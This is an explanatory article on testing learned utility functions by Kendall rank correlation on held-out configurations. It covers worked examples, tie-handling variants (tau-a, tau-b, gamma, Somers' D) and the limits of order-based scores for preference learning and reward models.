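# Testing a learned utility by Kendall rank correlation on held-out configurations

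## What is measured, with a first experiment

A learned utility is a function that a program fits to a person's stated preferences so that the program can choose among options for that person. A common way to test the function is to take options that were not used in the fitting, rank them by both the learned utility and the utility treated as correct, and compute how far the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, written τ or tau, which runs from −1 to 1. The meaning of the result depends on several choices that are easy to make without noticing.

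### Two utilities and a set of options

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. Its engineers can vary settings such as the size of the model and how many past transactions it reads. Each combination of settings is a *configuration*, and each gives a system with its own accuracy and running cost. We call accuracy and cost *metrics* and, for convenience, scale both to run from 0 to 1. Since the bank cares about what the system achieves and not about its settings, we can also describe a configuration by its metric values, such as accuracy 0.8 and cost 0.3.

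Higher accuracy and lower cost are both better, so the hard choices are between a more accurate configuration and a cheaper one. These depend on how the bank weighs accuracy against cost. The *true utility* is the function that captures this weighing by assigning every configuration a number, with higher numbers for configurations that are better for the bank. Probably nobody at the bank could write this function down, but the staff can look at two configurations and say which they would rather have. A program collects a few dozen such answers and fits a function to them, called the *learned utility*.

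The graph includes points that no engineer can achieve, such as perfect accuracy at no cost, and points that the bank may rule out because they exceed a fixed budget. The configurations that are achievable and satisfy the constraints make up the *feasible region*, which can change over time. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) concerns policies for allocating donor hearts, where each metric is an objective for the whole system, not a trait of one patient. The feasible region there may change with the patient population, the donor supply, clinical practice or the class of policies under consideration. The method therefore elicits preferences over a domain separate from the feasible region, so that the user can later evaluate the learned utility on whatever region is then current.

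The test also needs a final component, the *held-out set*, which consists of configurations that the tester kept out of the fitting and uses for the test. A function can reproduce the answers it was fitted to and still be wrong on other configurations, so agreement on the old ones would be weak evidence of agreement on new ones.

The test needs the true utility, but a real person's true utility is hidden. Researchers mostly get round this by simulation. They write down a utility function, use it in place of a person to answer the questions, fit the learned utility to those answers only, and then score the learned utility against the original function.

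### Counting pairs

Take any two held-out configurations. If the true and the learned utility put them in the same order, the pair is *concordant*; if the two utilities put them in opposite orders, it is *discordant*. Weisstein, in *Kendall Tau*, gives this as a rule about signs: multiply the difference in one quantity by the difference in the other, and the pair is concordant when the product is positive and discordant when it is negative. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n configurations, and no ties,

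τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The divisor is the number of possible pairs of n things. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 when the learned utility gets as many pairs wrong as right.

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose the bank's true utility is 2 × accuracy − cost and the learned utility is accuracy − cost. The learned utility includes the right metrics with the right signs but gives accuracy too little weight.

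| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost | True utility | Learned utility | True rank | Learned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 5 | 4 |

Five configurations make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The true utility ranks C above D, B above D and A above E. The learned utility reverses these three pairs because it rates cheap systems too highly. D climbs from third place to first, and the expensive A drops to last. The other seven pairs (C–B, C–A, C–E, B–A, B–E, D–A and D–E) are concordant, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

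The learned utility ordered seven in ten pairs correctly, which is a *pairwise accuracy* of 0.7. If p is the share of pairs in the correct order and there are no ties, the share of discordant pairs is 1 − p. Tau is the difference between these shares, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which here gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The conversion is useful because a tau sounds lower than the accuracy it corresponds to. A tau of 0.5 means three in four pairs are in the correct order, and a tau of 0.9 means 95 in 100 are.

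Some researchers report accuracy but not tau. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) fits a utility over properties of candidate drug molecules, such as binding affinity and half-life, and scores it by accuracy on the held-out fifth of 1,200 pairwise comparisons. One accuracy it reports is 95.75 percent, which would correspond to a tau of about 0.92, provided the comparisons are a fair sample of all the pairs and the labels contain no mistakes.

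Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed the coefficient as a measure of the relationship between two rankings of the same objects. Rider (1952), in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, a report for the US Air Force, used it to score a ranking against a correct one. In his example, a person tries to order four objects of the same size and shape by weight. Here, the learned utility's ranking replaces the person's, and the true utility gives the correct ranking. Rider also explains why the surplus of concordant over discordant pairs is divided by the total number of pairs. A surplus of six is a perfect result for four objects, which have only six pairs, but it could be a very poor one for a larger number of objects.

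In machine learning, *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) used tau to compare the order in which a search engine lists documents with the order the user would prefer. It then introduced a training method designed to keep the number of discordant pairs low. That method targets a ranking of documents for one query, and a utility over every possible combination of metric values is a fairly small extension of it.

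### The experiment of 2016

Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016) took that step at the company SigOpt in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*. Their problem was similar to the bank's. Automatic methods for tuning a machine learning system need one number to maximise, but the people who will use the system care about several competing metrics, such as accuracy and the amount of computation required.

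Their learned utility is a product with one factor for each metric:

u(f₁, …, f_N) = u₁(f₁) × u₂(f₂) × … × u_N(f_N).

Each factor is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the metric goes from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. With both equal to 1, the curve is a straight line, so equal gains in the metric count equally. With α = 1 and β = 2, it rises fast and then flattens, which describes diminishing returns. With α = 60 and β = 40, it stays near 0 until the metric approaches 0.6 and then rises steeply, which approximates a minimum requirement. Where less of a metric is better, the factor is 1 minus the curve. Because the factors multiply, one factor near 0 makes the whole utility close to 0, however good the other metrics are. Dewancker and colleagues chose a product over the more familiar weighted sum partly for this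 reason, expecting it to suit utilities with constraints.

For each data point, the program shows the user two configurations, and the user says which is better or that they are equal. The two always form a *trade-off pair*, meaning that each beats the other on some metric. The program doesn't ask about other pairs because the model already assumes that a configuration at least as good on every metric is at least as good overall.

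The program fits the model by maximum likelihood. The model gives α and β each a log-normal distribution, and the program estimates its centre and spread. When the user chooses one configuration, the likelihood is the probability, over draws of α and β, that the chosen configuration has the higher utility. When the user answers "equal", the likelihood grows as the two utilities get closer, relative to a tolerance that the program also estimates. For N metrics, there are 4N + 1 parameters to fit. The likelihood has no simple formula, so the program approximates it by random sampling.

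Questions cost the user time, and the experiment compared three ways of choosing them:

- Random search picks the pairs at random.
- Pair entropy looks for the two configurations whose difference in utility is most uncertain under the current fit, and measures that uncertainty by the variance of the difference.
- Single entropy does the same but keeps the winner of the previous question as one of the two, and searches only for its opponent.

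The experiment replaced human users with simulated ones, whose answers came from nine known test utilities. Four are weighted sums. Two are the F₁ and F₂ scores, standard ways of combining a classifier's precision (how many of its alarms are real) with its recall (how many real cases it catches). The other three contain a constraint, such as "minimise f₁ subject to f₂ > 0.6". If both configurations in a question violated the constraints, the simulated user rated them equal. Each method was limited to 10N questions, where N is the number of metrics (20 questions for two metrics, 30 for three). The two entropy methods started from 5N randomly selected configurations.

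Dewancker and colleagues generated 10,000 random configurations for each test utility, which gives nearly 50 million pairs, and computed tau between the true and learned utility values. They drew from the whole range of metric values because, they say, nobody knows the feasible region in advance, so the learned utility has to be accurate throughout that range. Each figure below is the mean of five runs on the same held-out set, and "s.t." stands for "subject to".

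| Test utility | Random search | Single entropy | Pair entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| max f₁ + 2f₂ | 0.8756 | 0.8542 | 0.8618 |
| max f₁ + 10f₂ | 0.9422 | 0.9448 | 0.9615 |
| min f₁ s.t. f₂ > 0.6 | 0.6507 | 0.6805 | 0.6893 |
| max 2f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂) | 0.8844 | 0.9028 | 0.9039 |
| max 5f₁f₂/(4f₁ + f₂) | 0.8949 | 0.8950 | 0.9120 |
| max f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃ | 0.8490 | 0.8018 | 0.7805 |
| max 5f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃ | 0.8738 | 0.8516 | 0.8311 |
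| min f₁ s.t. f₂ > 0.6, f₃ < 0.2 | 0.2949 | 0.3154 | 0.3257 |
| max 2f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂) s.t. f₃ > 0.95 | 0.2309 | 0.2088 | 0.2648 |

The six utilities without a constraint look good, with scores between 0.78 and 0.96. By the conversion above, the learned utility ordered roughly 89 to 98 percent of pairs correctly after 20 or 30 questions. The two utilities with three metrics and a constraint look poor, at 0.21 to 0.33. The two-metric utility with a constraint falls in between, at 0.65 to 0.69.

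Dewancker and colleagues conclude that their model appears to perform well, and say little about the two low rows beyond suggesting more work on "capturing certain utilities". If there are no ties, a tau of 0.3 means that the model orders 65 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing. But a constraint can produce many ties, and the two common versions of the coefficient, tau-a and tau-b, treat ties differently, so it would be premature to call those two rows failures.

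The choice of questions affects the score much less than the choice of test utility does. Pair entropy scores best in six rows and random search in the other three, where the test utilities are all weighted sums, but the methods never differ by more than about 0.07 within a row. Random search also takes far less computation because it does not refit the model after every answer, and Dewancker and colleagues describe its performance as noteworthy.

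### The same test in current software

Software tutorials now use this test as a routine check. *BoFire* (Dürholt, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source Python package for planning chemistry experiments in real laboratories. One of the package's tutorials, *Preference Learning with the Pairwise GP*, sets up a true utility over two inputs, a smooth hill with its peak at (0.7, 0.3). It draws 40 random designs (configurations, in the terms used here) and simulates an expert who compares 120 random pairs of them. The code adds random noise to both utilities before each comparison, so the expert occasionally prefers the worse design. The tutorial then fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes no particular formula for the utility, and tests it on 500 new random points. Tau is 0.894, which means the model puts about 95 percent of pairs in the right order. This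 is one run on one very smooth function, so it perhaps shows little beyond the fact that the code works.

*Learning an Objective Function through Interaction with a Human Chemist* is a tutorial for GAUCHE, a Python library for machine learning on molecules. It also uses a simulated chemist, which compares molecules by a known property without error. The code randomly splits the molecules into four fifths for fitting and one fifth for testing, draws 500 comparisons among the fitting molecules, and repeats the whole procedure 20 times. Mean tau is 0.797 on the molecules used in fitting and 0.720 on the held-out ones, so testing only on the fitted molecules would overstate how well the learned utility ranks new ones.

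Both tutorials use the same type of Gaussian process model from BoTorch, though with different settings. The chemist in the GAUCHE tutorial gave about four times as many answers as BoFire's expert, all of them correct, yet the tau is 0.17 lower. A hill over two inputs is presumably much easier to learn than a property of complex molecules. Whatever the reason, a tau from one problem is a poor standard for judging a tau from another.

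## Deciding whether to score order or error

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the utility values. Mean squared error, a more familiar test of a fitted function, averages the squared differences between the function's predictions and the true values. But people's choices do not determine the numbers that mean squared error compares, which is a basic problem when testing a learned utility.

### Choices fix an order but not a scale

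*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives the usual definition from economics, in which a function u represents a person's preferences if u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. This depends only on which value is larger, so applying any strictly increasing function to u gives another function that represents the same preferences.

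For four configurations with invented true utilities u of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, we can compare three learned utilities: u itself, 100u + 7, and u cubed.

| Configuration | u | 100u + 7 | u³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2 | 27 | 0.008 |
| G | 0.5 | 57 | 0.125 |
| H | 0.6 | 67 | 0.216 |
| J | 0.9 | 97 | 0.729 |
| Mean squared error against u | 0 | 4,389 | 0.089 |
| Kendall's tau against u | 1 | 1 | 1 |

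All three functions rank every pair of configurations the same way, so no number of pairwise comparisons could distinguish them. Yet their errors range from zero to more than four thousand.

The 2016 experiment at SigOpt would have had the same problem. Its learned utility cannot exceed 1, while the test utility f₁ + 10f₂ goes up to 11, so an error computed directly from the two would mostly measure the difference in scale.

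A tester can reduce the mismatch by multiplying the learned utility by a positive constant and adding another constant, both chosen to fit the true values as closely as possible. This rescaling removes all the error when the learned utility is 100u + 7. When it is u³, rescaling cuts the error from 0.089 to 0.008 but cannot remove the rest, because u³ is not a linear function of u. In a simulation the tester knows u and can compute the remaining error, but scoring by that error penalises the learned utility for missing a shape that the answers gave no information about.

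In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out the corresponding limits for sequential tasks, where a reward function scores each step and a person compares whole stretches of behaviour by their total discounted reward. For steps that can occur, noise-free comparisons never determine the overall scale of the rewards. In the worst environments, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero could be applied to the rewards without changing the comparisons. In the best ones, only the scale is undetermined, presumably because comparing totals shows how several small rewards trade off against a large one.

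### What a noise model adds

Real people sometimes give different answers to the same question, and this inconsistency can carry information about sizes. The Bradley-Terry model, the most common model of such answers, assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73.1 percent and a gap of 6 gives 99.75 percent. We can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the gap from the frequency of a choice. The functions u, 100u + 7 and u³ predict different frequencies, so we can distinguish them with enough data. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information about the reward than noise-free ones, but that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

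The link function, the curve that turns a utility gap into a preference probability, is an assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows one way to derive the Bradley-Terry curve, which is to assume that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true utility of each option and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model. Suppose people prefer x to y 73.1 percent of the time and z to y 99.75 percent of the time. The utility gap between z and y is then 6 times the gap between x and y under Bradley-Terry, but about 4.6 times under Thurstone. Both models put the three options in the same order, and the data from these two pairs aren't enough to determine which ratio is right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic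 Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader family of models, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

How often people prefer one answer to another may also not measure how much the difference matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to a chatbot's answer, one correcting an obvious spelling mistake and the other correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements about the same size. They also note that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to show how often people prefer each answer.

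The last difficulty is less serious when the utility has a simple form, because the program can then pool answers across pairs. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, study a version of Bradley-Terry in which each option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. They prove that unlimited data identify the weights if and only if the feature differences between compared options together cover every dimension. With limited data, their bound on the estimation error grows exponentially with the largest utility gap, because when one option is chosen nearly 100 percent of the time, a tiny change in that frequency means a large change in the gap. For example, 99.75 percent corresponds to a gap of 6, and 99.9 percent to 6.9.

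*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if people's answers do not follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward depends on how the program sampled the options for comparison. Two teams could ask the same people about different pairs and arrive at different rewards, even with unlimited data. Measuring error in utility units therefore makes sense in a simulation where the tester has built in the noise, but is harder to defend for human answers.

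### How error and order limit each other

Suppose that the tester has rescaled the learned utility û and that it now differs from the true utility u by at most e on every configuration. If u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than 2e, the learned utility can't reverse the pair. At worst it understates x by e and overstates y by e, so

û(x) − û(y) ≥ u(x) − u(y) − 2e > 0.

If each learned utility is within e = 0.05 of the true one, true utilities of 0.70 and 0.58 become 0.65 and 0.63 at worst, which is still the right order. True utilities of 0.70 and 0.62 could become 0.65 and 0.67, which would make the pair discordant.

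The resulting guarantee for tau depends on how close together the true utilities are. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of pairs with a gap of at most d is 2d − d². For d = 0.1 this is 19 percent, so if all pairs with a larger gap are ordered correctly, at least 81 percent of pairs are in the right order and tau is at least 0.62. If the true utilities are close together, there may be no guarantee. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and the learned utility assigns the same configurations 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The largest error is 0.03, but all six pairs are discordant and tau is −1. Choosing by this learned utility would select the worst of the four configurations and lose 0.03 in true utility, which is perhaps too little to notice.

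Conversely, a learned utility can order the configurations perfectly and still have large errors. Let the true utilities be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the learned ones 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Tau is 1, but the two middle configurations are each wrong by 0.7. Subtracting 0.35 from every learned value makes all four errors 0.35 in size, and no other choice of scale and constant gives a smaller maximum. Under the learned utility, the second-best configuration looks almost as good as the best one, but it is much worse.

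### Predicting answers is easier than recovering weights

Another argument for scoring order comes from what a program can learn from comparisons. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, analyse utilities that are weighted sums of features scaled from 0 to 1, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. They consider two goals. The first is to predict which option in a new pair has the higher true utility, where the error is the probability of a wrong prediction. The second is to recover the weights, where the error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

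In passive learning, the pairs come from a distribution the program doesn't control. When the answers contain no noise, the program can efficiently learn to predict them whatever the distribution, because each answer shows which side of a dividing plane the difference between the two options lies on, and finding such a plane is a standard problem with a known solution. To get the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the program needs a number of comparisons proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε, where m is the number of features. The guarantee covers new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs.

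Even with noise-free answers, no finite amount of data guarantees recovering the weights. Ge and colleagues give a counterexample in which one option always beats the other on every feature. Since no weight is negative, everybody gives the same answers, so the weights can't be inferred from them. With two features, the true weights could be (0, 1) and the learned weights (1, 0). The learned utility would then predict every answer for this distribution correctly, even though its weights are as wrong as possible. This is a worst case, and a distribution with plenty of trade-off pairs, where each option is better on some feature, would narrow down the weights. Still, it suggests that passive data can be enough to pass a test of order but may not be enough to pass a test of the weights. A perfect score on this distribution also wouldn't carry over to trade-off pairs, since the same learned utility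 would get every one of them wrong.

Noise changes both results. Under Bradley-Terry or Thurstone noise, no method can learn to predict efficiently for every distribution, because a distribution may consist of pairs with almost equal utilities, where the answers are close to coin flips. Efficient prediction is possible again if such pairs are rare enough and the distribution is well behaved (roughly, spread out without sharp concentrations and with thin tails). For recovering the weights, a known form of noise can help. If the answers follow Bradley-Terry and the differences between the compared options vary enough in every direction, the program can recover the weights from passive data. Even a pair in which one option wins on every feature is then useful, because the size of the gap can be estimated from how often the "wrong" answer occurs.

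Ge and colleagues also show that a program can recover the weights efficiently if it chooses the questions itself. With two metrics, both better when higher, the only unknown is the weight w on the first metric. The program can offer a gain of 0.3 on the first metric for a loss of 0.3 on the second, and the user accepts if w is above 0.5. If the user accepts, the next offer can be a gain of 0.1 for a loss of 0.3, which tests whether w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten answers leave one about 0.001 wide. For m features, the number of questions grows in proportion to m log(√m/ε). With noisy answers, the program repeats each question and uses the majority answer. The SigOpt experiment is closer to this active setting, since it asked only about trade-off pairs and two of its three methods chose their questions, but its utilities were not all weighted sums.

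### Good rankings from inaccurate models

Order can be a useful target even when the true values are measurable. In *Using Bad Learners to find Good Configurations*, Nair, Menzies and colleagues (2017) studied software whose options affect its running time or other performance. Squared or relative error is well defined here, but measuring a configuration means running the software, and for some systems the models of the time were wrong by as much as 80 percent. Nair and colleagues asked whether such a model could still find a fast configuration.

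Nair and colleagues used 21 scenarios based on 9 software systems, among them a video encoder, the SQLite database and the Apache web server. In each scenario they split the configurations at random into a training pool (40 percent), a testing pool (20 percent) and a validation pool (40 percent). The program measured one training configuration at a time, refitted a regression tree and checked it on the testing pool. In the rank-based version, it stopped after three additions failed to improve the mean rank difference, which is the average number of places between a configuration's true rank and its predicted rank. This measure is not Kendall's tau, because the formula averages displacement, although they describe it as a count of wrongly ordered pairs. In the earlier example of the bank, the five configurations are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1 places out, which gives a mean rank difference of 1.2.

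The rank-based method was compared with two existing methods that rely on relative error. Progressive sampling stops when that error no longer improves, and projective sampling extrapolates the learning curve to estimate how many measurements are worthwhile. The final comparison used the configuration that each model predicted to be best in the validation pool. On average, the rank-based choice was 1.4 places from the true best, against 0.77 for progressive sampling and 0.93 for projective sampling. The median was 0 for all three.

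The rank-based method usually needed far fewer measurements for this. In 8 of the 21 scenarios it needed about a tenth as many. In one scenario with Apache Storm, a system for processing streams of data, it took 33 measurements, compared with 251 for progressive sampling and 576 for projective sampling. The configuration it chose there was typically five places from the best, whereas the other two methods usually found the best one. Progressive sampling needed fewer measurements than the rank-based method in 4 scenarios, mostly on systems that were easy to model accurately.

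All three methods fit the same kind of regression tree to measured values but differ in when they stop. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a model can be too inaccurate to predict performance and still be good enough for choosing a configuration, and that a tester can find this out early by checking the ranking. But a rank difference doesn't measure how much time the user loses, since a configuration five places from the best may be a millisecond slower or a minute slower.

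### Choosing among the measures

There is no standard measure for models of this kind. *Learning Software Configuration Spaces* (Pereira, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on learned models of software configurations and counts 50 evaluation metrics. It also lists six purposes for the models, including predicting performance, finding the best configuration and explaining the effects of options. Pereira and colleagues attribute the variety of evaluations mainly to differences in purpose and in the systems studied.

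The table lists the five main candidates for scoring a learned utility. The second column shows each applied to the bank's five configurations from the earlier example.

| Measure | Bank example | What it ignores | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.59 (0.03 after rescaling) | The order, except through the errors | Both utilities are in the same meaningful unit, such as money |
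| Pearson correlation | 0.72 | Any added constant and positive scale factor | Sizes matter and there is evidence about them |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 | All sizes of differences in utility | One large misplacement is worse than several small ones |
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | Sizes, and how many places apart a reversed pair is | The score should convert into a share of correct pairs |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.70 | The same as tau | The test data are separate comparisons and not a full ranking |

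The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line. Changing u to 100u + 7 therefore does not affect it, but replacing u with u³ lowers it to 0.93 on the four configurations F to J, even though the order is still perfect. Using it on a utility fitted to noise-free comparisons would again test a shape that the data did not determine.

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and it differs from tau in how it treats distance. Suppose six configurations have true ranks 1 to 6. One learned utility swaps three pairs of neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6). Another moves the fourth configuration to the top and keeps the rest in order. Both reverse three of the fifteen pairs, so tau is 0.6 for both. Spearman's correlation is 0.83 for the three small swaps and 0.66 for the one long jump, because it squares the number of places each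 configuration moves. Which is worse depends on the use. For a shortlist, the long jump could be more harmful, since it puts a mediocre configuration first.

Tau converts directly into pairwise accuracy, but it counts every pair equally. In the bank example, the learned utility reverses A and E at the bottom of the ranking, which does the bank no harm. It also reverses C and D at the top, so the bank gets D and loses 0.15 in true utility. Tau also counts reversals between configurations that are nearly equally good. Benavoli discusses models in which people can't tell such options apart, so a low tau could partly reflect mistakes that the user would never notice.

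### When the order is not enough

Even a perfect order is not enough for some uses. Suppose the bank wants to maximize its expected utility and can either keep a system with a known utility of 0.6 or switch to an untested one, which is equally likely to be the best possible (utility 1) or the worst (utility 0). Switching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the bank should keep its current system. Now suppose the program has learned u³, where u is the bank's true utility. It scores the current system at 0.6³ = 0.216 and the gamble still at 0.5, so it recommends switching. The program's tau is 1 because cubing preserves the order, but following its recommendation lowers the bank's expected utility by 0.1.

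The transformation leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but moves 0.6, and an average depends on how far apart the values are. For the same reason, asking a person to choose between gambles can reveal how far apart their utilities are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that consistent preferences between gambles determine a utility up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, a result Skalse and colleagues apply to reward functions. Questions about gambles can therefore distinguish u from u³, which questions about guaranteed outcomes can't. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that noise-free comparisons of outcomes don't contain enough information to work out the best policy in an environment with chance events.

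Many automatic tuning methods choose between gambles, though this can be easy to overlook. They pick the next configuration to try by its expected improvement, which is an average over uncertain results. A learned utility that ranks configurations correctly would still identify the best one already tried, but if it gets the sizes of the differences between them wrong, the search could try a different configuration next.

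The distinction between order and error also matters for reward models that score a language model's responses. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest reward. Replacing the reward r by 100r + 7 or r³ never changes which response comes first, so only the order matters. Sun and colleagues use this to argue for "order consistency", the view that a reward model is good enough if it matches the true reward up to an increasing transformation. This is right for choosing among responses to one prompt, but not for training that maximises an average reward.

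Most training of language models on preferences maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution of responses, measured by KL divergence. With a penalty weight of β, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of a response with reward r by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards 0, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2. After training, their probabilities are 0.6, 11.8 and 87.6 percent. With the cubed rewards 0, 0.216 and 1, they are 0.7, 1.9 and 97.4 percent. With 100r + 7, practically all of the probability goes to the best response. Adding 7 has no effect, but multiplying by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100. Fixing the permitted distance from the original model instead of β removes the effect of the factor of 100, but not the effect of cubing.

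Averaging over prompts leads to the same problem, even without any penalty. Whitfill and Slocum compare two language models on three prompts. Model B gives slightly better answers to two of them, worth 0.2 each, and model A avoids a critical medical error on the third, worth 100. Counting wins favours B by two to one, although A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons of responses to the same prompt can select the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and available models. Rankings within each prompt don't measure how large a gain on one prompt is relative to a loss on another.

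They propose asking annotators directly for the size of each preference. Five annotators stated how much they would pay for the better of two responses, in more than 25,000 comparisons, and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer per comparison than choosing alone. On held-out data, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with a mean squared error about 56 percent smaller than a model trained on the choices through Bradley-Terry. Some advantage was to be expected, since only the first model had trained on dollar amounts. The annotators also never actually paid, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to them at every level. Still, the result suggests that the amounts contain information about the size of preferences that Bradley-Terry does not recover from the choices.

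## Computing tau when configurations are tied

The two lowest-scoring test utilities in the 2016 SigOpt experiment both have a constraint, which can tie most of the pairs in a held-out set. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and how much ties lower tau depends on which version of the coefficient the program computes.

### Where ties come from

Two configurations tie in the true utility whenever the person is indifferent between them. If the bank can't use any system above its budget, then all such systems may be equally bad, however accurate they are. Configurations can also be equally good past a threshold, as when a fraud check already takes less than a tenth of a second and making it faster may add no value.

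People may also fail to notice small differences, but the resulting ties don't behave like equal numbers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a paper on testing automatic metrics that rate translations, gives the example of scores 1, 2 and 3, where a difference of 1 counts as a tie. Then 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 1 doesn't tie with 3. Equal utility values can't reproduce this pattern, so a tester would have to store it as a list of tied pairs.

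Rounding can create unintended ties in the learned utility. In the model of Dewancker and colleagues, the factor for a metric that should be low is 1 minus the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a beta distribution. With α = 20 and β = 80, this factor drops steeply around 0.2, which suits a constraint such as f₃ < 0.2. But when f₃ is above roughly 0.6, the CDF is so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, stores it as exactly 1. The factor is then 0, which makes the whole product 0, so all such configurations are tied whatever their other metrics are. Rounding can also break a real tie by making equal utilities differ slightly, just as 0.1 + 0.2 differs slightly from 0.3 in this arithmetic.

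### Four coefficients

The common coefficients all start from S, the surplus of concordant over discordant pairs, and differ in what they divide it by. Let N be the number of all pairs, N_true the number that the true utility puts in some order, N_learned the number that the learned utility puts in some order, and N_both the number that both do. Then

- tau-a = S / N
- tau-b = S / √(N_true × N_learned)
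- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma = S / N_both
- Somers' D = S / N_true

Without ties, the four divisors are equal and so are the coefficients. A second version of Somers' D divides by N_learned, and Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, describes tau-b as the geometric mean of the two versions, with their common sign. He finds tau-a easier to explain than tau-b. If two lecturers mark the same exam scripts and their tau-a is 0.7, the probability that they agree on the better of two random scripts is 0.7 higher than the probability that they disagree.

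We can add a rule to the example of the bank's five configurations that cost must not exceed 0.35. A, B and E break this rule, so they now tie at the bottom. The true utility still ranks C first and D second, so it orders seven of the ten pairs. The learned utility is still accuracy − cost, which wrongly ranks D above C. We can compare it with a version that is flat above 0.4, so that C and D tie, and with two versions that make no mistakes.

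| Learned utility | S | tau-a | tau-b | Gamma | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy − cost | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same, but flat above 0.4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All seven pairs correct, no ties | 7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All seven pairs correct, same ties as the truth | 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, S is 6, N_learned is 9 and N_both is 6, so tau-b is 6/√(7 × 9) = 0.76 and gamma is 6/6 = 1. Gamma is perfect even though the learned utility ties C and D, the only two systems the bank can use. Gamma is therefore a risky measure for this test, because tying pairs that a learned utility would otherwise get wrong can raise it.

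The last two rows also resolve an apparent disagreement about whether tau-b can reach −1 and 1 when there are ties. Deutsch and colleagues describe it as a modification of tau-a that can, whereas *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) states that it can't. It can reach 1, but only if both utilities tie exactly the same pairs and agree on all the others. Each utility assigns every pair +1 or −1, depending on which configuration it ranks first, or 0 if it ties them. Tau-b is the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists, and by the Cauchy inequality it equals 1 only when the lists are identical.

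### What software returns

Someone who calls a standard function and reports "Kendall's tau" has probably computed tau-b. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, computes tau-b by default, offers the variant tau-c as an option, and has no separate tau-a. The R function cor() also returns tau-b, according to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*. Stata's ktau command calculates both tau-a and tau-b.

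Comparing every pair is slow for a held-out set as large as the one from 2016. Newson (2006), in *Efficient Calculation of Jackknife Confidence Intervals for Rank Statistics*, credits Knight with a 1966 method whose running time grows in proportion to n log n. The program sorts the configurations by true utility, breaking ties by learned utility, and lists their learned utilities in that order. Each discordant pair appears in this list as a larger number before a smaller one. The program then sorts the list by merging sorted halves. Each time it moves a number from the second half ahead of k numbers remaining in the first, it adds k to the count of discordant pairs. A group of r equal values contributes r(r − 1)/2 tied pairs. Subtracting the discordant and tied pairs from the total gives the number of concordant pairs.

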